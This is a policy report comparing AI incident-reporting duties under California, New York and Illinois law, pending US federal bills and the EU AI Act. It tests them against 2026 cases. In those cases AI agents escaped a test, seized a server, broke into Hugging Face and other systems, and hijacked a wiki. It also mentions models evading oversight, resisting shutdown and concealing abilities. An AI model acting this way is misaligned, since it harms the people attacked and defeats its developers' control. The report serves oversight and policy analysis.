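All three states allow for a future federal system. California and New York may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as their own. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then no longer has to report separately under the state's rules. New York still requires developers to send it a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to the federal government. California doesn't, so Cal OES could have less information than it does now. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits.

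The White House's Super Intelligence Force was working on a reporting process in October. If it published the process as guidance, with a definition and a deadline, a state might be able to designate that guidance. A developer that had chosen to follow the guidance would then violate state law if it failed to comply, even if the guidance was not binding under federal law. Congress could also override the state laws altogether.

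### Why the definition is narrow

California's legislators chose narrow definitions partly because a broader bill had failed. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Eight of California's members of Congress had written to Newsom opposing the bill and calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Wiener told KQED that he worked with the governor to make SB 53 a bill that would be meaningful "and that he would sign".

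The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an early version of SB 53 as taking a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. The committee held another hearing on 11 September 2025 because of substantial amendments on the Assembly floor, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). One of the changes the committee listed narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", so an earlier draft had covered some events that harmed no one. If those included loss of control, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in under that draft.

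The final law broadened the definition of a catastrophe, though some other changes favoured the companies. The early version set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the final law reduced the first figure to 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The findings at the start of SB 53 also support restraint to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though the compute threshold already achieves much of this. A narrow definition also limits the burden on Cal OES, the state disaster agency, which must review every report a developer files. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of events, most of which had caused no known harm, and the agency would gain little from reading about all of them.

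### The case for a wider definition

Arnold and Llerena object that a government doesn't need a special report to learn of a disaster that has killed 50 people. Reports are most useful earlier, when only the developer knows something is wrong. The legislature also gave early warning as the law's purpose, writing in its findings that timely reports should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". But three of the four kinds of reportable incident require harm that has already happened.

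They also object to making the duty depend on whether a model was deceptive or increased the risk of catastrophe, because answering those questions may require the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. They would instead have companies report what would most change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Reports would contain more detail than current laws require. To limit the burden on companies, they suggest periodic reports, longer deadlines for less urgent events, and allowing anonymized and combined reports. The states could reserve the narrow definitions for duties that burden companies more.

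Some of these terms would also be hard to apply, since "unexpected" could describe much of what happens in an AI laboratory. A simpler addition would be any case in which a model gains unauthorized access to someone else's computer. An engineer could usually tell whether this had happened without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. This addition would have covered Hugging Face, Anthropic's three organizations and probably the Australian Medicare portal, but not the thousands of failed escapes during tests.

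Wiener has defended SB 53 as a strong law, but he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident because it could be triggered in several ways. He wrote both bills and was running for Congress, so he had an interest in saying the vetoed bill would have worked. Calvin agreed that it could have helped, mainly through mandatory audits and a duty to prevent such incidents. Encode was among the organizations behind SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis, so Calvin was criticizing a law his own group had supported. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they had no regrets, and Khanna argued for federal regulation instead.

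### Attempts to widen the laws

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, publicly asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, about a month after learning of the break-in. It is unclear whether the request changed the definition of a critical safety incident. New York narrowed its own definition by amendment in March, and Illinois adopted the narrower definition in July.

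A spokeswoman for Newsom answered criticism of the veto by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the department has set up a form for public comments, described in its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. But the review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, so it could change which companies have to report, while changing what they must report would take a new bill.

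New York's office will have more freedom, because the RAISE Act lets it write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. It could ask for the logs, timelines and causes that the basic report leaves out. The office probably could not extend reporting to a case like Hugging Face, because the act itself defines what counts as an incident.

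## Which federal laws already require a report, and what has Congress proposed?

No federal law in force in 2026 specifically requires AI developers to report AI incidents. Federal rules require some companies to report cyberattacks, but generally only attacks on themselves. The company attacked in July was Hugging Face, and the rules probably didn't require it to report either. Three bills in the House of Representatives would require developers to report AI incidents. All three were still in committee at last report, and they will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

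### Duties on the victim

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. It applies to 16 sectors, including energy, health care and information technology. CISA, which will receive the reports, published a proposed rule in 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). They would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

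These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule should take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Companies had complained about the cost and overlap with other federal rules. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into making the final rule fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

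Hugging Face might have been exempt even if the rule had been in force in July, because the proposal leaves out many small businesses. If the rule had covered the company, it would have had to report by around 14 July, three days after it apparently detected the intrusion. CISA would then have learned of an attack by an unidentified agent two days before the public did.

OpenAI would not have had to report what its agents did to Hugging Face. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes CISA's rule as one for companies that "become victims of cybersecurity incidents". OpenAI was arguably a victim too, since its agents had taken over one of OpenAI's own servers by 5 July. But it could have said that it started the test itself, or that losing a server it could rebuild was not a substantial incident.

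The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI was publicly traded in July. Google, Microsoft and Meta are, but the rule concerns attacks that endanger a company's own systems or data, so it would not by itself make Google disclose that a Gemini agent had broken into someone else's network.

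Defence contractors have 72 hours to report a cyber incident to the Pentagon, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. The standard contract clause mainly covers incidents that affect sensitive defence information or the systems that hold it. OpenAI has worked for the Pentagon, so some of its contracts may well include the clause, but no public account suggests that the agents reached defence information.

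| Duty | Deadline and recipient | Hugging Face, as victim | OpenAI, as source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | 72 hours, to CISA | Not in force; later coverage depends on size and sector | Not in force; no duty for attacks on others |
| SEC rule | Four business days from finding the incident material, in a public filing | Not publicly traded | Not publicly traded |
| Defence contract clause | 72 hours, to the Pentagon | Only if the attack affected defence information or work under such a contract | The same |

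Federal civilian agencies must already report cyber incidents, according to MeriTalk. If an AI agent broke into an agency's systems and the agency noticed, the government might therefore learn of it from the agency's report.

Requiring the victim to report makes sense when the attacker is a criminal, who will not file a report. But in an accident like the one in July, the attack comes from a company that has a legal department and a record of what its agents did. The three House bills would require that company to report.

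### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) on 25 June, two weeks before the agents' first action in Hugging Face's timeline. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. A developer on that list would have seven days to report, starting when it knew or reasonably believed that one of these things had happened:

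- a model behaved as if it was trying to evade human oversight, deceive people, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission;
- someone stole the model's weights or made a credible attempt to, or the model tried to copy them out itself;
- a model showed abilities that could seriously assist cyberattacks or help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
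- a model showed, without prompting, that it could greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for security or safety.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) also covers some near misses. The developer must report a near miss if an event of one of these kinds was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was avoided only through luck or somebody else's actions. The British test in which an open-source maintainer refused an agent's malicious code is a fairly good example, if the software was important enough. The medicine agent's mistaken order, which the pharmacist cancels, would not count because a wrong dose is not on the list. Commerce could add such errors by regulation if it linked them to serious harm to public safety.

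Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in by 27 July. The bill excludes behaviour that a developer elicits "solely through an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", but only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would behave in production. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, but not an attack on a real company, and one of the two models had been publicly available since 9 July. If the takeover of OpenAI's internal server on 5 July had also counted, a report would have been due on 12 July, while the agents were still inside Hugging Face.

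A developer would have to report what happened, when it discovered the incident and any safeguard failure it knew of, then send updates as it learned more. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours if a report showed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. A developer that broke the rules could owe up to $2 million a day.

The bill addresses the fear that a report will become evidence. Nobody could use a report in a lawsuit or prosecution against the developer that filed it, and no federal, state or local agency could use it to regulate the company or bring an enforcement case. Officials could still act on the information to prevent harm, enforce the reporting duty, and prove the same facts from other sources. These protections should encourage candour, but they would also limit how the government could respond. If a report showed that a company's safeguards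 were poor, Commerce could base restrictions on it only to address a danger to national security or public safety.

The bill's other weakness is its breadth. It requires reports of attempts to evade oversight even if they fail and harm no one, so Commerce could receive many reports of minor misbehaviour. Commerce would also receive reports of models' capabilities mixed with reports of their actual behaviour.

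### The AI Kill Switch Act

Moran also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July with Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The bill would require covered developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, restrict or shut down their models, and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* lists four kinds of incident:

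- unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down;
- concealment of an ability from monitoring;
- a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last term means risky model actions that the developer did not intend, according to The Straits Times. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* gives some of the bill's examples: a model ignoring instructions while working in critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions, interfering with a monitoring system or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. The term covers incidents in which nobody is hurt, so it is much broader than the loss of control that developers must report in California.

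After a covered incident, the Homeland Security secretary could issue an emergency order through CISA, in consultation with the Commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, so CISA might first tell a developer to limit access or turn off one capability, for example. The company would carry out the order itself and preserve the model's weights and operational records for investigators. Officials could check compliance through audits and inspections. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

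The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, even though its supporters cite the case. The bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began in a test, and an unreleased model did most of the hacking. Lieu could argue that the incident was no longer part of the test once the agents reached the internet, but the bill would be much clearer with explicit wording to that effect.

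The bill's financial thresholds could also exclude new systems. It covers a system only if its training used more than $100 million worth of computing and it earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. It would qualify only if regulators treated OpenAI's earlier models as part of the same system and counted their income.

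Most of the 2026 incidents whose origin is known, including Anthropic's break-ins and the Medicare case, also began in tests or training. The testing exclusion would therefore leave out many of the cases that made the bill seem urgent.

The bill's date helps explain the mismatch. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced its part in the attack. The bill therefore can't have been just a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident", which is one of the criticisms in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

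Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Reason he doubted that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. In July, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week after Hugging Face had contained them, so an order to shut them down would have come too late. Thierer also warned of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do no more than the law requires.

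### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on the same day that Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive incident reports and license outside auditors.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, uses California's term "critical safety incident" and much of its wording, but leaves out the condition that someone die or get hurt. Under the bill, a developer would have to report loss of control of a frontier model or unauthorized access to a model's weights even if nobody was harmed. The exception for evaluations applies only to the deception provision, so a developer would still have to report a loss of control that happened during a test.

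Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in by 23 July, 72 hours after it concluded that its agents were responsible. It could have argued that the break-in wasn't a "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. But that would have been hard to argue, because the agents got onto the internet against OpenAI's wishes and attacked another company for days without OpenAI's knowledge. The Medicare case would be less clear, because OpenAI might say it could have stopped the model at any time if it had noticed.

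The bill would require a report nearly as short as California's, but the Under Secretary could require more by regulation. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The penalty would be up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The reporting provisions in this bill and the AI Incident Reporting Act would not require the developer to tell the victim.

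Commerce would also get information from auditors. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by Commerce. The auditors would examine the company's unredacted records and report to Commerce and the company simultaneously at least every six months. If they concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce secretary, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Under the White House Accord, by contrast, auditors report to the company's directors.

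The secretary could then suspend the model, including its use inside the company. An initial order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. The bill sets the same thresholds for a catastrophe as California's law, so the attack on Hugging Face probably would not have justified an order. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit improvised measures like the export letter to Anthropic, though the government could still cite a different reason.

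### Testing bills and voluntary reports

Other proposals would tell the government more about models without making developers report incidents. Before OpenAI's July announcement, Senator Mark Warner proposed that companies with the most powerful models submit them to the NSA for testing before release. He then cited the break-in as proof that the testing was needed. His plan would make the review compulsory, but like the voluntary review, it would not cover a developer's internal experiments.

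H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the Commerce Department's testing centre into law and give it $20 million a year, twice its 2026 budget. More money would not by itself bring the centre any incident reports. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million but withdrew it because he couldn't yet say exactly what the centre would need.

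A companion proposal, the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would have NIST run a voluntary reporting programme and a national database for AI vulnerabilities and failures.

The idea goes back to at least 2024. That June, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub where AI companies could report accidents, security breaches and dangerous abilities. A Senate bill, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, had gone to committee in May but never left it.

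In September 2024, House members introduced the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. The bill would only have directed NIST to add AI flaws to the national vulnerability database and study whether voluntary incident reporting was needed, according to Congress Docket's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024). The House science committee approved it by voice vote five days after it was introduced. Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) lists no further action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

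In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stronger bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) explains that the bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior" such as hiding abilities from operators. The definition also includes major harm to the labour market, which would be hard to report as a single dated event.

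### Where the bills stand

The most recent account of most of these bills dates from 26 November, so the table gives the last known step for each.

| Proposal | What developers would report | Recipient and deadline | Would it have covered Hugging Face? | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Evasion of control, theft of weights, dangerous abilities, some near misses | Commerce, 7 days | Probably | Sent to House Energy and Commerce Committee, June 2026 |
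| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Serious harm, sabotage, concealment, loss of control | Homeland Security, 15 days | Probably not | In House Homeland Security Committee, November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Access to weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control, dangerous deception | Commerce, 72 hours | Probably | Sent to two House committees, July 2026; Trahan outlined changes in November |
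| Warner's testing proposal | No incident reports; models go to the NSA before release | NSA | No | Proposed by July 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | No known incident duty | None | No | Approved by House science committee, June 2026 |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) | Flaws and failures, voluntarily | NIST, no known deadline | Only if OpenAI chose to report | Introduced in the House |
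| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Information for a testing programme | Energy Department | Unclear | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Transparency and risk assessments; incident duty moved into the FRONTIER Act | Not settled | Unclear | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

Obernolte and Trahan wrote the draft Great American AI Act, then turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte and Lieu have a broader package, the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), which combines more than 20 older proposals and includes support for whistleblowers. No committee has yet debated and amended that package.

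Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass his kill switch bill in the weeks before the new members take office. That seems optimistic for a bill still in its first committee. He will have more influence in January, when Democrats take control of the House and he becomes chair of their caucus, but he would then have to introduce the bill again.

### Preemption

When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law prevails. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Both are called preemption. A federal "floor" sets a minimum and lets states be stricter, while a "ceiling" stops them from setting stricter rules.

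As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets, which suggests that it would also override existing laws, despite the word "new." States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors, their rules for businesses and people that use AI, and control over their own purchases.

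California's emergency services office would presumably stop receiving mandatory reports. The state's attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules. On paper, California would hear about more kinds of incident, and sooner, but it would lose the power to widen the definition of an incident later.

Commerce would have 180 days after the bill became law to set up its reporting system. If the state duties ended immediately, a developer might not have to report to anyone for almost six months.

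The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have preempted state rules for only three years. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preempt weaker state laws and keep more protective ones, but she had not released the text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast. Courts might have trouble deciding which law was more protective. New York, for example, defines an incident more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act does but can fine a repeat offender $3 million for one violation.

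The AI Incident Reporting Act has no clause displacing the states' reporting duties. It would affect the states only by exempting federal reports from state public-records requests and limiting how state officials could use them. A developer might therefore have to report the same incident to Commerce and to offices in all three states.

### One national rule or several state laws

Obernolte and Trahan want a uniform national standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations", according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Engineers who are still trying to stop an agent could then focus on that instead of helping lawyers write to four state offices. The state rules on incident reports are fairly similar, though, because the three states use the same definition and ask for nearly the same information.

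A better argument for a federal rule is that an agent can attack companies in several states and abroad within an hour. A state emergency office can do little about most of those attacks. Federal investigators and intelligence agencies have a much better chance of connecting them.

Lieu accepts that federal rules could replace state ones once Congress sets a "reasonable standard", but he told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a ceiling. After President Trump signed an executive order on AI in December 2025, Lieu's office said that "only Congress can establish a national framework that preempts state laws". If the state reporting duties ended before Congress did so, developers would have no AI-specific reporting duty in the United States.

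Losing the current state laws would do little harm, since they probably did not cover the most important incident of the year. The harm from preemption therefore depends mainly on the federal definition. If Congress kept the FRONTIER Act's definition of loss of control, officials would learn of many more incidents than they do under state law. But California and New York both began with broader definitions and narrowed them before their laws took effect. If Congress did the same and also barred states from requiring more, no state could correct the mistake.

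### What the developers want

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. It took a similar position in California and Australia. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said that it would prefer federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them.

The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September, including Google, Meta and xAI, said only that it "may make sense" to turn the Accord's commitments into law.

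OpenAI and Anthropic have commercial reasons to support a reporting duty. Both have already disclosed embarrassing incidents, and a law would make competitors that have disclosed less do the same. A single federal rule could also spare them stricter state laws. Their support may still be sincere, but a company gives up little by supporting mandatory rules in general. Its view on whether a break-in during an internal test should count as a reportable incident would be more informative, because the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act would probably treat the events of July differently on that point.

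## What does the European Union require?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission "without undue delay". Commission officials say OpenAI and Anthropic told them about the break-ins before making them public in July. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required either company to report them, because the break-ins began in internal tests and the Act mainly regulates products on the European market.

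The EU passed the AI Act in 2024. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026) calls it the first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence. The Act contains two separate reporting duties, in Articles 55 and 73.

### Who has to report, and from when

Article 55 applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is roughly the company that puts a model on the market under its own name. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and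 to national authorities where appropriate. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement and the AI in medical devices, to report incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. Providers report to the AI Office instead if it supervises the system, as it generally does when one company makes both the system and the underlying model. The law firm Freshfields explains that if a hospital or another user discovers an incident and the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the user takes over the provider's duties.

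Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even if Article 73 kept its old date, it will probably produce few reports before the other high-risk rules apply. For now, frontier developers mainly need to comply with Article 55.

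### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
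- serious harm to property or the environment.

One serious injury or serious damage to property is enough to make an event a serious incident under Article 3(49), so the definition covers many events that fall short of a catastrophe under California's law. But the harm must have happened. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the large-scale risks that developers must address, but a loss of control that causes no harm is not a serious incident.

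The medicine agent's tenfold dose would be a serious incident if it seriously harmed a patient, but the order that the pharmacist cancelled would not be. Even then, the agent's provider might not have to report the harm under Article 73. For AI systems that are medical devices, the article requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because EU medical device law has its own rules for reporting injuries.

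The definition refers to AI systems, while Article 55 is about models. The European Commission says in its published answers to common questions that the rules for both apply to AI agents, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an AI system.

### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The reporting deadlines are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote and the AI Office published on 10 July 2025. Article 55 itself does not specify a number of days. The Code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets the deadline for a first report by type of harm, counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

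| What the incident led to | Code of Practice | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
| A "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states | No separate deadline | 2 days |

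A first report under the Code gives the incident's dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, and the model's part in it. The company also describes its response and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the incident remains unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it sends a final report that includes an analysis of the root cause. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarizes the same schedule. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

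The AI Office should learn far more from such a report than Cal OES would from California's four short items. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. Article 55 lacks this useful rule. METR and Redwood Research could not run the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

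The Code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that a company must reassess its whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. It must also consider near misses when it identifies a model's risks. The pharmacist's case would therefore belong in the developer's risk assessment if the developer had signed the Code, but it would not start any of the deadlines.

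### Who signed the Code

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the incident rules. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Article 55 applies whether or not a company has signed the Code, so it binds Meta too. Its second paragraph lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may also comply by other appropriate methods, so Meta would have to show in some other way that its reporting was good enough. A signatory that missed a deadline would break its commitment but not necessarily the law, because the Commission would still have to decide whether the delay was "undue".

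### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. Under the Code, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July if the break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach, or by 4 August if it caused serious harm to property.

It is uncertain whether the break-in did enough harm to count. Nobody was hurt, and other customers' models and datasets were unaffected, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. But the agents took login credentials and private source code, which could reasonably count as serious harm to property. If they also saw personal data, the break-in might have breached EU privacy obligations. The Code's separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches suggests that companies are expected to report serious ones, but a voluntary code cannot add another kind of harm to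 the Act.

The bigger dispute is about unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary in Huxiu, argues that this exclusion and the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" together leave a structural gap, because the developer's duties, including incident reporting, seem to depend on a release. On this reading, a developer would not have to report a break-in by a model it kept in-house, however much harm the model did. The research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an in-house model of this kind.

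However, the other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been publicly available since 9 July. If customers in the EU could use it, OpenAI had placed at least one of the models on the European market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. It would be harder to argue that an attack by unreleased models alone was reportable.

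An unreleased model may itself also be covered. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume a model is exempt because it stays in-house. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes a model used for purely internal processes only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, although its paragraph on incidents doesn't use that word.

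The Act's exemption for research does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not intend such a test, but its agents were operating on the real internet. Hardwareluxx reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Act could apply if a model escaped its test environment and the escape affected the EU market. Experts cited in the same report thought the Act did not apply to these incidents.

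The official's view makes sense as policy, because an attack does a company the same harm whether or not the attacking model was for sale. But the definitions depend mainly on what the developer offers on the market, and the official relied instead on what the model did there. The Commission also has an interest in a broad reading, which gives it more power. If the harm was serious enough, OpenAI probably had a duty to report the break-in, mainly because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved.

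### What the companies told the Commission

*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, in The Indian Express, reports that both companies informed the Commission of their incidents directly, before the incidents became public. Commission officials said this on 31 July, two days before the Commission could enforce the rules.

OpenAI must therefore have contacted the Commission by 21 July. If it told the Commission that its own agents were the attackers, it did so within a day of concluding this, well before the Code's five-day deadline. Anthropic discovered its break-ins by 24 July and made them public on 30 July, so it told the Commission within six days.

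This is better evidence than the single anonymous account of OpenAI's briefing in Washington, because the Brussels officials described what their own institution had received. They did not say whether the companies had filed formal reports under Article 55, but one said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", which suggests the first contacts were informal.

### The report about the German wiki

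On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier publicly confirmed that OpenAI had filed a formal incident report on a much less damaging case, its agents' hijacking of a dormant German wiki in the spring. The agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts there over two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. "Incident reports are not just a tick-box," Regnier said, adding that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned.

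He did not say when OpenAI had filed the report or under which provision. Hennis, who works for a training company, doubts that OpenAI had to file it. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and filling an abandoned wiki with messages falls well short of serious harm to property. OpenAI may have reported the case anyway because the press had just exposed its silence. The Code also makes reporting less risky by stating that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing".

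If the Act did cover the wiki, the report may have been late. Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about the hijacking for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September, and the longest deadline in the Code is 15 days. Outsiders can't check this without the date of the report.

The Code suggests monitoring public forums as one way for developers to notice what their models are doing. A developer could have found the wiki posts this way, but The Next Web reported that outside researchers found them first.

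### Enforcement since August

The AI Office's new powers began on 2 August. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* describes how they build on one another:

- Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, including through independent experts with access to the model.
- Article 93 lets it require a provider to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

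The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion, far more than under California's law. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". She also said that being based in the United States does not exempt a developer from EU enforcement.

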